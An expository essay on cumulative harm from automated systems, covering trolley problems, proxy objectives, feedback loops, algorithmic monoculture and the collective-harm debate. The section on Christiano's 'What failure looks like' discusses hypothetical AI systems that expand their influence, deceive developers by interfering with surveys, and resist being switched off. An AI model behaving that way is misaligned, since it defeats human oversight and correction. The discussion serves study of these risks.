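# Cumulative harm from optimised systems: the slow trolley problem and the question of blame

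## The slow trolley problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Many automated systems make the same kind of small decision over and over. A social media feed picks the next post, a lender's model scores the next applicant, and a pricing program sets the next rent. Companies usually build or train such a system to increase or reduce some measured quantity, called its objective, such as minutes spent on the feed or defaults on loans. "Slow trolley problem" is a label for cases where such a system harms people through many small decisions over time, with no single moment of choice. No decision does serious harm alone, and nobody can pick out the one that did the damage. The label is only descriptive, not an established term in philosophy or computer science, and it has no recognised author.

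The name comes from the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may kill one to save several. The two problems seem to have little in common. The easiest way to connect them is to list the ordinary trolley problem's assumptions and then drop them one at a time.

### The ordinary trolley problem

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled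 by the judge. Foot explained the difference by distinguishing the duty not to injure people from the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, and people do not generally have the same duty to help as they have to avoid causing injury.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). She asked why the driver may turn the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up a healthy person for organs that would save five patients. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that some writers now use "trolley problem" for a style of thinking in which a few people choose between a few actions whose outcomes the author has fixed in advance.

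The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, listed the features that examples in this style share. Everyone knows for certain what each option will cause. The agents are individuals, never institutions. The possible victims are identifiable people close at hand. The decision is a one-off, so readers do not ask whether the principle that settles it would work across many cases. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) gives a version of this list that includes a short causal chain between the decision and the outcome.

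Fried considers these assumptions ruinous. She argues that, outside crime, virtually all harm comes from socially useful conduct that puts as yet unidentified people at some risk, and that principles drawn from trolley cases cannot settle when such conduct is permissible. Others disagree. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments that trolley cases are irrelevant to self-driving cars. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, in a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, treat imposing a risk as a harm in itself. The doctrine of double effect, under which people may sometimes cause as a foreseen side effect what they may not aim at, could then cover chances of death as well as certain deaths.

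### Dropping the assumptions

The first assumption to drop is certainty. Foot knew it was artificial, and remarked that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. She put the uncertainty aside because she was testing a principle about intention. Suppose instead that a tram entering the track has one chance in ten million of killing somebody. Such a gamble is usually measured by its expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Here that is one ten-millionth of a death, and hardly anyone would hesitate to steer down that track to save a minute.

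If a city's trams take that track ten million times a day, the city should expect about one death a day, although each run is exactly as safe as before. The driver had to decide which way to steer now, but whoever draws up the timetable has to consider what all the runs will do together. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) applies this to the designers of nursing robots and self-driving cars, who determine how large numbers of machines will handle hundreds or thousands of similar situations. The article calls their position a "compound decision problem". Such designers choose a decision rule, the general way in which a system turns inputs into outputs, rather than any individual output.

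Slow cases also lack identified victims. The tram driver can see six particular men, but in a slow case the victims are whoever turns out to be unlucky in a large population, and their injuries may look just like injuries that would have happened anyway. Foot's paper opens with a case of this kind, though it never became as famous as the tram. She wrote that it is all right to raise the level of education in a country even though we can predict from statistics that more people will kill themselves, but that it is not all right to kill people to aid cancer research.

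The remaining feature is the single chooser, which the slow version replaces with an organisation. Some of its staff pick the objective, others collect the data, others approve the release, and software then produces outputs that no person looks at. The software alone would not make the problem slow. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) takes a dilemma from press coverage of automated vehicles in which a child runs into the road as a self-driving car approaches a tunnel, and the car must pick between two crashes, each almost certain to kill. A computer has replaced the driver, but the moment of choice, the near certainty and the victims are all still there. Writers on self-driving cars also describe a "statistical trolley", which is closer to the slow version. It is a traffic situation so common that over a million repetitions some accidents are bound to happen.

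Without the four assumptions, the total harm may be predictable even though no one ever chose it. Philosophers can still dispute whether some earlier act, such as approving the decision rule, was the real choice.

### An invented example

Fixed numbers make these cases easier to think about. The following example is invented, and so is every figure in it.

A ranking system selects posts for one million people. An inference is one output of a trained system for one case, here the ranking of one post. The system makes ten inferences a day for each person, or 3,650 a year. Each inference adds a one-in-ten-million chance that the person will develop a serious illness. Without the system, 10,000 of the million would develop the same illness each year. This is the background rate, and the cases above it are the excess harm.

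| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 |
| Inferences per person per year | 3,650 |
| Inferences per year in all | 3,650,000,000 |
| Added chance of illness per inference | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Expected extra cases per year | 365 |
| Background cases per year | 10,000 |
| Expected cases per year in all | 10,365 |

The figure of 365 is 3.65 billion divided by ten million. It is an expected value, so the actual count would vary somewhat from year to year.

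How serious this looks depends on what a person can see. A user's chance of falling ill within the year rises from 1 in 100 to about 1.04 in 100, and few people would notice or care. Someone at the company who saw the totals would see about one extra serious illness a day. A doctor would see 10,365 patients with the same disease, of whom roughly 3.5 per cent would have stayed well without the system, but would have no way to tell which ones.

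In real cases, it is much less clear whether a system caused the harm. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) has a category for harms that are embedded across society and slow to appear, and warns that even low-stakes decision systems can cause them. It lists mental health problems from social media as a speculative example, and reports evidence both for and against many of the harms in the category. The invented example treats causation as settled, which leaves only the question of who is accountable for the 365.

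### Accumulative harm and the tyranny of small decisions

Philosophers noticed this pattern in pollution before anyone noticed it in software. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called it accumulative harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, reports Feinberg's definition as harm that the actions of many people bring about when no single person's action is sufficient to cause it. In his example, no one car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the emissions of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level.

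Feinberg defines accumulative harm in terms of many people, so his wording excludes the ranking case, in which one company's system was sufficient for the whole excess. To include this case, the definition has to refer to acts instead, so that accumulative harm is harm that many acts produce together, each of which would be harmless or nearly so alone.

The economist Alfred Kahn described something similar in markets almost two decades before Feinberg, in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints, he supposes that a hundred consumers each choose some option and that the market responds with one large change equal to the sum of their choices. The consumers would not necessarily have voted for that change if asked. Each decided in too narrow a context, and they can end up as victims of their own choices. Kahn noted that a businessman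 usually makes bigger decisions than consumers do, and that each reflects an attempt to add up in advance what many customers will do over time.

### Who acts, and how often

With exhaust fumes and market choices, many people each act once, or at least each add a little to the harm. In the invented example, one system acts many times. Many systems can also act many times, as when several companies run feeds that the same people use. All three structures can produce the same expected number of cases. If 3.65 billion people each did one thing that had a one in ten million chance of making somebody ill, there would be 365 expected cases. There would also be 365 a year if ten companies each made one inference a day for each of the million users, and each company's share would be 36.5.

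The cases differ in who can see the total and change it. One driver among millions can do nothing noticeable about the air. A company running the only ranking system could in principle add up the effects of its own inferences and switch the system off. If there were ten companies and one stopped, nine-tenths of the excess would remain. Kernohan thinks the number of sources also affects which kind of moral argument is available. On this view, the language of rights is adequate when pollution has only one source, but it cannot justify protecting people from public, accumulative harms, where regulators should aim to protect people's interests instead. By that reasoning, the lone ranking company looks more like a lone polluter than a motorist, however many inferences its system makes.

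Real arrangements can mix the structures. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. The prices come from one algorithm, but a landlord has to accept each of them, so the case can be described as one system acting or as many people acting.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing repair

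"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about automated harm often slide between them.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it produced it, as a storm can produce a flood. By a common test, an act was pivotal if the harm would not have happened without it, everything else held fixed. By stipulation, the ranking system is causally responsible for about 365 illnesses a year, though nobody can say which. People can also contribute to harm by leaving things alone. Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it, and described one form of allowing as forbearing to prevent, in which someone could stop a sequence already under way but does not. A manager who inherits the ranking system and leaves it running is in roughly that position, at least if keeping a system running counts as allowing and not as doing.

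A person is blameworthy if they deserve moral criticism. Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blameworthiness. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently in a way relevant to the harm. The knowledge condition requires that they knew of the harm or the risk, or could reasonably have known. They need not have intended the harm. Foot recalls a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. The merchants did not plan for anyone to die, but she says both morality and the law would consider them murderers.

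A person can meet one of the two conditions, knowledge and control, without meeting the other. Suppose an analyst at the ranking company finds the 365 cases in the data but has no authority over the system, while an engineer who could retrain it has never seen the analysis. An executive who read the analysis and kept the system running would meet both conditions. When a large staff each contributed a part, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, which is called the problem of many hands. Blame may also seem to depend on moral luck, meaning things outside a person's control, as when two firms release equally well-tested systems and only one of them makes people ill.

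Liability is a duty to pay for harm or repair it, and it can exist without blame. In accident law, people are liable under negligence for injuries that arise from unreasonable risks they imposed, and under strict liability for injuries that arise from the characteristic risks of an activity, even if they took proper care. Several philosophers hold that the contributors to a collective harm should together cover the victims' costs. Jubb, a political theorist, doubts that this holds generally. He starts instead from the idea that people should have as much control over their own liabilities as is compatible with others having the same.

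So the ranking company might owe compensation for 365 illnesses even if nobody who worked there deserves blame. It would still have to work out whom to pay, since 10,365 patients have the same disease and none of them can show that the system caused their own case.

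## How an optimised system adds small harms together

The invented ranking system is assumed to make about 365 people ill each year. In a real system, something has to make the small effects build up, because thousands of small effects in random directions would mostly cancel out. Four mechanisms can do this: a constant bias, an objective that leaves out the harm, feedback from a system's outputs into its training data, and the use of one model by many organisations. Each is modelled below with simple assumptions and mostly invented numbers. The arithmetic shows what follows if the assumptions hold, but not how often real systems behave this way.

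### A constant bias outgrows random error

Suppose each inference shifts a person slightly along some scale, such as how anxious they are. The average shift is 0.05 units in the harmful direction, but single shifts vary with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1 unit, twenty times the average. If the shifts follow a bell curve, 52 per cent of inferences move the person in the harmful direction, so an inspector who looked at one output would find almost no evidence of the bias.

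The total error from bias grows in proportion to the number of inferences. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of that number.

| Inferences | Time at ten a day | Total from bias | Typical total from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 days | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 40 days | 20 | 20 |
| 3,650 | 1 year | 182.5 | 60.4 |

After a year, only about one person in 800 would have ended up on the harmless side of where they started.

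A company with a million users could notice much sooner. Averaging over a million people divides the noise by a thousand, so with one inference per person the company could measure the shift of 0.05 to within about 0.001. It would need a comparison group of similar people who did not use the system, and the noise would have to be independent from person to person. The effect of a frightening news story that upset everyone on the same day, for example, would not average out.

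The effects also have to last. If 1 per cent of the accumulated shift fades between one inference and the next, the total from bias levels off at 5 units and the typical noise at about 7, so the bias never exceeds the noise. Whether a slow harm exists can therefore depend on how quickly people recover, which nobody can learn from the outputs. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) similarly warns against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

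### An objective can reward harm that nobody chose

The bias assumed in the arithmetic above may come from the system's objective. A company may want its users to be informed or happy, but it can't easily measure that, so it trains the system on a stand-in such as minutes spent on the feed. Training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those that kept users on the feed longer. A side effect influences training only if it changes the number of minutes.

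Suppose the ranking system can show either a calm post, which holds a reader's attention for 60 seconds, or an alarming one, which holds it for 61 seconds and carries the one in ten million chance of illness. Training favours the alarming post. The extra second matters little to a reader, but over ten million inferences a day it adds up to nearly 2,800 hours of attention. Training does not take the illness into account, so it would favour the same post even if the risk were a thousand times higher.

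Sick people may stop using the feed, but the attention lost would probably be too small to cancel the gain from an alarming post. Suppose that everyone who falls ill gives up the feed for a year, and that each of them would have spent half an hour a day on it. The company then loses 657,000 seconds of attention per illness. At one illness per ten million inferences, that is about 0.07 seconds per inference, while the alarming post gains a full second. The loss would have to be about fifteen times larger to cancel the gain, even if the training procedure could trace it back to the right posts.

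The illnesses can occur without anyone at the company wanting them or knowing about them. Harm arises when a harmful output scores slightly better than a harmless one on the easily measured quantity that stands in for the real goal. Using a stand-in doesn't always do harm. Search engines are also optimised for easily measured quantities, and they have given people much better access to information than they had before.

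That is more likely when the designers specify a goal and leave the method open, which *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* calls underspecification. The paper gives the example of a system meant to predict what users will like. Depending on how its developers train it, it can improve its results by shifting users' interests instead of predicting them better.

### Feedback turns outputs into data

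Companies often retrain a system on data that its earlier outputs helped produce. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses how this can affect software that decides where to send police patrols.

Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area, and the proportion of each colour represents the software's current estimate of that area's share of crime. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The unpatrolled area contributes no data. The model is generous to policing because it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and record only real incidents.

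Suppose a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be in proportion to crime, which would mean sending the officer to A on about 48 per cent of days and to B on 52 per cent. In the model, B's share instead approaches 100 per cent, because the officer finds slightly more crime per visit there and each discovery makes another visit to B more likely. A head start for A only delays this. If 90 per cent of the balls belong to A, it will receive on average 89.1 per cent of the new ones, so its share gradually falls.

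Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on drug crime figures for Oakland, California. The two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first should have got 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but in the simulations it ended up with all of them.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely. With a long record, the old split persists. If two areas with equal crime rates started with 609 and 379 incidents, the software would keep dividing patrols between them at roughly 62 to 38 and would never detect that the rates were equal.

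Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and their reports weaken the loop but don't end it. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, and equal weight on reports and discoveries, the equations give A 46.4 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 47.6. But this assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities were using, and its predictions still seemed vulnerable to the loop even with many reports from residents.

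They propose discarding some of the data. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A, 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there should be discarded, but only 10 per cent of those they discover in B. In simulations, this brought the urn close to the true rates, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. At least in this model, retraining need not produce a runaway loop, and an operator could prevent one without changing the prediction software.

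The policing model keeps crime rates fixed, so the loop distorts only the data. On a feed, the people may change as well. Li and colleagues describe a spiral from media research, in which people choose content that fits their interests, the content alters those interests, and the altered interests guide the next choice. A company that retrains on these choices can't easily tell which preferences its users brought with them and which its feed produced.

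Li and colleagues hypothesise that the loop may be tighter for conversational assistants. A feed mostly selects from posts that already exist, but an assistant can write a new answer to the user's latest objection and may draw on it again in a later session. They also point out that other experiences can weaken a spiral as well as strengthen it.

### Shared models make the same mistake everywhere

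Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use one model in the same way, with no loss of accuracy, the chance is 30 per cent. The average suitable applicant still receives three wrong rejections from ten applications, but now three in ten suitable applicants are rejected by every employer and the other seven by none.

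Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring its effect on individuals by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate that independent decisions would produce. The ratio is 1 if the decisions are independent, and about 51,000 for the ten employers sharing one model.

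The ratio can exceed 1 without any software, since human recruiters may share the same prejudices. Suppose every employer wrongly rejects half of the suitable applicants 20 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent of the time. The average is still 30 per cent, but about 52 applicants in a million will fail everywhere, nearly nine times as many as before. One has to compare software with the human decisions it replaced before saying that it made things worse.

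Companies can also share only part of a system. In experiments on three datasets used in fairness research, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data more reliably failed the same people. The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and the similarity of outcomes depended heavily on the method of adaptation. Real hiring is also less uniform than the ten-employer case, because a vendor may customise its product for each client and the client may consider other information. So 30 per cent is the extreme result of complete sharing, and most real arrangements probably fall below it.

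In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask when such rejections wrong anybody. They count a decision as arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that one such rejection usually doesn't wrong the applicant, since a private employer has no general duty to choose sensibly, though there are exceptions, notably in criminal justice. But if the same arbitrary rule governs much of a sector, it can shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't be justified even on the weak ground that it helps the employer.

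Standard fairness checks may miss the problem, because a model can have equal error rates for men and women and still reject the same individuals everywhere it is used. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary rule.

Monoculture can hurt employers as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the vendor, the second firm hires from a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire. Its own recruiter would have ranked the candidates independently and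 might have spotted someone the vendor underrated. Under certain conditions, each firm gains by using the vendor whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

The loss in their examples is small. In one example with three candidates, the total quality of the hires is about 4 per cent lower than with human recruiters. In another with three firms, the average value of a hire is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of how rankings go wrong, sharing a ranking has no effect, and under some conditions a firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

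Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, generalised the model and proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the worst total that can result when each firm acts in its own interest, so the firms always get at least half of the best total.

The proof compares the best arrangement with an equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its own source of advice. Earlier firms in the equilibrium may already have taken some of the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium already contains that much value. If not, more than half was still available, and the firms could expect to secure at least that much by each switching, one at a time, to the advice they would use in the best arrangement.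 Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, together they must already have at least half.

Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but the limit depends on the advice being more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The limit is weaker if the advice is systematically biased, and there is no limit if the bias can be arbitrarily bad. The total also measures only the quality of the people hired, so it leaves out the harm to a good applicant whom every firm turned down.

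### Harm at the scale of a society

Some writers expect similar processes to change how whole societies make decisions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* connects this to four features that make a system more agentic: underspecification, acting without a human intermediary, behaving as if pursuing a measurable goal, and making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For a literature review, a search engine leaves a researcher to choose and read the papers, while a more agentic system would complete the review given only the topic.

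Systems with more of these features give people fewer chances to notice harmful side effects. The paper predicts that these systems will weaken people's power to make decisions collectively and concentrate power in a few hands, in addition to causing the slow, society-wide harms mentioned earlier. It also argues that people remain responsible, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm.

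Li and colleagues argue that safety researchers neglect harms of this kind because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is easier to picture. They use "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through repetition, order, memory or feedback. Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant may make every other explanation harder to consider. If the person is later found to be isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or they may have turned to it because they were already isolated.

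This position paper says that its example illustrates a risk but does not show that the risk occurs in every system. It does not rank gradual harms above sudden ones, and it notes that a gradual change could help bring about a later catastrophe. Repetition can also help people. The paper cites studies in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while after using them. A change in the user is therefore not enough to show cumulative harm, and anyone who alleges it has to name a bad outcome and show how it relates to the system.

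In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a more drastic possibility. The first half of his story is a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and human reasoning about what kind of future people want gradually loses influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals. In the second half, training produces patterns that tend to expand their own influence and can eventually cause sudden breakdowns. He thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't involve a malicious system that suddenly surprises its creators.

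*Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarises the first half and gives maximising positive feedback from the system's operator as a typical stand-in goal. At first, most people would be much richer than today, and the world would look great to them.

### Objections to Christiano's account

Critics reply that such large claims need strong evidence. New technologies usually do more good than harm, and people usually restrict the uses that hurt them. A slow catastrophe would give them time and an unusually strong reason to act.

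A more specific objection is that hiding the harm would require a capable system. Suppose a police system reduces reported crime while actual crime continues. Independent surveys would reveal the difference, so to hide it for years the system would have to interfere with the surveys and overcome the people who objected, which would take planning and a broad understanding of the world. But a system with those abilities could probably learn to follow a vague instruction such as "make the city safer", so its developers would have less need for a crude measure. If it deceived them anyway, the problem would be a capable system with the wrong goals, which is a more familiar worry than many small effects adding up.

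Christiano agrees that the systems would understand what they were doing. He thinks people are the ones working by trial and error. They don't know how the systems work, so they have to choose between them by results they can measure. A system that does what its evaluators would rate highly may look just like one that really helps.

The disagreement depends on how good the evaluations are. Society can spend far more on studying a deployed system than a developer can spend on each training example, and critics expect long studies to catch what training missed. Christiano expects a smaller gap between what training and the longer studies catch, because developers will look for training methods that also do well in those studies.

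Christiano also thinks that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outperform others and so gain control of more resources. His critics answer that a firm that cares only about revenue growth may go bankrupt, that the largest technology companies can afford to sacrifice some profit, and that governments already regulate finance and health care against much smaller dangers. The effects of millions of systems with different simple goals might also largely cancel out, as random errors do. For Christiano's story to work at the scale of a society, those effects would need something in common, and the most obvious candidate is competition for money or influence.

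It is also unclear why people would not switch the systems off. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion automated employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had created could stop them from reversing the change. This explains why a late attempt to switch the systems off would fail, but not why nobody would try earlier. Christiano answers that AI progress may speed up so much that serious efforts begin only a few years before it is too late. His account therefore depends on a forecast about how fast AI will progress, which the four mechanisms don't need.

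Christiano does not think ordinary news feeds steer the future in the way he fears. If a feed increases political polarisation as a by-product, he thinks it is roughly like a toaster, which makes more toast but doesn't plan for a world full of it. In A/B testing, a company tries different versions on different users and keeps the one that scores best. He thinks this comes much closer to what he fears, because doing it on a larger scale and over longer periods would push the world towards whatever the company was measuring. The invented ranking system is more like the toaster, because it can make 365 people ill every year without any plan and without becoming more capable.

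## Arguments about whether one small contribution is wrong

Any one inference by the invented ranking system adds so little risk that somebody could defend it by saying it made no difference. Drivers, voters and shoppers can say the same about their own small contributions. If this excuse works for every contribution, nobody did anything wrong, even though the contributions together did serious harm. Philosophers have argued about the excuse for about fifty years, mostly using imaginary cases about people.

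### The harmless torturers

The standard cases come from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. According to Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover inspired Parfit's discussion.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, adapts Parfit's harmless torturers so that there is only one victim. A machine with a thousand settings gives the victim electric shocks, and each of a thousand torturers turns its dial up by one notch. At the lowest setting there is no current, and at the highest the victim is in agony. But neighbouring settings are so close together that the victim can't tell them apart. Each torturer can therefore say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him. (In a related puzzle by Warren Quinn, one person turns up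 such a dial on himself.)

Another of Parfit's cases involves a benefit. Ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour it into a cart that will go into the desert, where the men will share the water equally. If everyone contributes, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little for him to feel. So each person seems to have no reason to give up the water.

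Parfit answered that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The thousand turns of the dial together cause agony, so each torturer acts wrongly.

This leaves open which acts belong to the set. A torturer could reply that his turn made no difference, so the harmful set consists of the other 999. Parfit proposed further principles to settle this, but he conceded in 1986 that they left out the acts he wanted to include. Christopher Kutz instead counts people as participants if they intend to do their part in a joint project, but most drivers and shoppers have no such intention.

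Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a looser test. People participate if they add to whatever quantity produces the outcome, such as the water in the cart, and enough others do too. Nefsky (2023) tests this in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* with the example of a vending machine. Two starving hikers have no money, and the machine sells granola bars for four dollars each without giving change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The quarter does add to the money in the machine, so on Wieland and van Oeveren's test its owner has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky finds this implausible because the quarter can't help the hikers.

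She also points out that people could pass the test by adding one drop to the cart and keeping the rest of their pint. If all ten thousand did so, the men would share a single pint. Membership of the group therefore can't be the whole explanation. A good explanation has to give people a reason to do what would relieve the thirst if enough of them did it.

### Kagan's expected-harm argument

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks that most people who use the excuse are wrong about the facts. He is defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The torturers look like a serious problem for this view. The thousand turns are bad because of their result, but a consequentialist seems unable to criticise any one turn if the result would have been the same without it.

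One simple response is to divide the harm equally, so that each torturer is responsible for a thousandth of the agony. Kagan rejects this because a person's share may have nothing to do with what the person changed. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, but four of them could have saved all 25 without the fifth. If the lives are divided equally, each person would get credit for saving five. The fifth person could then justify joining a group that doesn't need them instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die.

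He prefers to use expected harm. His main example is a shop that sells chickens from factory farms. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold, so one purchase in 25 triggers an order and the rest change nothing. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 25 divided by 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for each bird sold.

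Kagan then corrects a mistake in this description. If the 50th customer had walked past the counter, the next one would have bought the 50th chicken and triggered the same order. Whether a purchase makes a difference therefore depends on the total for the day, not on the customer's place in the queue.

| Chickens sold in the day | Crates ordered | Crates if one customer had bought nothing |
|---|---|---|
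| 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 67 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 6 | 5 |

If 67 people buy a chicken, nobody's purchase makes a difference, but if 150 people do, every purchase does, because any one of them could have prevented the sixth order of 25 chickens by staying away. The customer doesn't know what the total will be. One total in 25 is a multiple of 25, so the chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25 and the expected harm is still one chicken.

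The size of the butcher's order doesn't change the expected harm. If the butcher orders 144 chickens for every 144 sold, each customer has a 1 in 144 chance of triggering an order for 144, which averages one chicken per purchase. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer enjoys eating it, so he concludes that people should not buy one.

In a passage that Budolfson quotes, Alastair Norcross applies the same reasoning to a whole industry. Suppose 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, and producers cut production, by 250,000 birds a year, only when 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, so the expected saving is 25 birds a year, the number that person used to eat.

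A customer with better information could get a different answer. Kagan imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who can prove that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. A 67th purchase would change nothing. Kagan accepts that the expected harm is then zero, and that a consequentialist has no objection to the purchase unless it has other effects, such as encouraging other people to eat chicken. But he thinks customers hardly ever know this much.

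### Whether some act must make a difference

The case of the torturers is harder for Kagan. A customer might trigger an order, but a torturer has no chance of making the pain worse if no two neighbouring settings on the machine feel different. Kagan replies that such a machine is impossible.

If the victim were asked "Are you in pain?" at each setting, the answer would be no with no current and yes after a thousand turns. But if every setting felt exactly like the one before it, the victim would have to give the same answer each time. So at least one turn must change how the victim feels.

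The change can be small. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. A victim who compared the two settings directly might miss the difference, but might notice it by comparing each with no current. Kagan concludes that at least one torturer makes things worse, and that each risks being one who does. In his view, all cases of this kind work like the chicken shop, although some have many small triggers and others a few large ones.

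Nefsky rejects arguments that every case must have a threshold, as Asker (2023) explains in *The problem of collective impact*. Part of the dispute is about vague words. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a collection of grains into a heap, though a million grains obviously make one. "Pain" may be vague in the same way. When asked about pain, a victim near the borderline could say no at one setting and yes at the next without feeling any different, because either answer would be acceptable. Kagan denies that this is possible. He takes the answers to be spontaneous reports of how the victim feels, so different answers must reflect different feelings. Anyone who thinks people can be unreliable about their own borderline sensations will find this the weakest step in the argument.

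Nefsky makes a similar point about overfishing. Suppose everyone in a village takes one fish too many and the fish population can no longer replenish itself. Kagan thinks there was probably some unknown point at which one more fish made the difference, while Nefsky suggests there might have been no such point. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that people often see vagueness where graded harm would explain the case at least as well. On this reading, each extra fish taken might make the population recover a little more slowly, which would be a definite harm even though the phrase "able to replenish itself" is vague.

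The post also argues that the expected total harm is about the same whether each act adds a little harm or has a small chance of triggering a lot. If a thousand acts together do a certain amount of harm, each may do a thousandth of it or have a one in a thousand chance of triggering all of it.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, takes Nefsky's criticisms seriously but says they don't show that Kagan's conclusion is false. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further than either Kagan or Gunnemyr would like, suggesting that in some cases there may be no definite fact about whether a small contribution played any causal role.

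The problem is less troubling when the harm is easy to count. It may be unclear whether turning a dial has made somebody's pain worse, but we can tell whether a farm has raised another 25 chickens.

Even if every act has some chance of making a difference, the expected harm may be too small to matter much. If a thousand torturers share a single victim, each torturer's expected contribution is a thousandth of the agony. Nefsky raises a similar worry about the water case, where a person's interest in keeping a pint might outweigh the chance of very slightly relieving someone's thirst.

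But the water case has ten thousand beneficiaries. If relief is proportional to the amount of water, a pint does as much good shared among them all as it does given to one man. Most people would think it wrong to keep a spare pint from a man in agony. The comparison assumes that many tiny benefits can add up to one large one, which some philosophers deny.

### Buffers between an act and its effects

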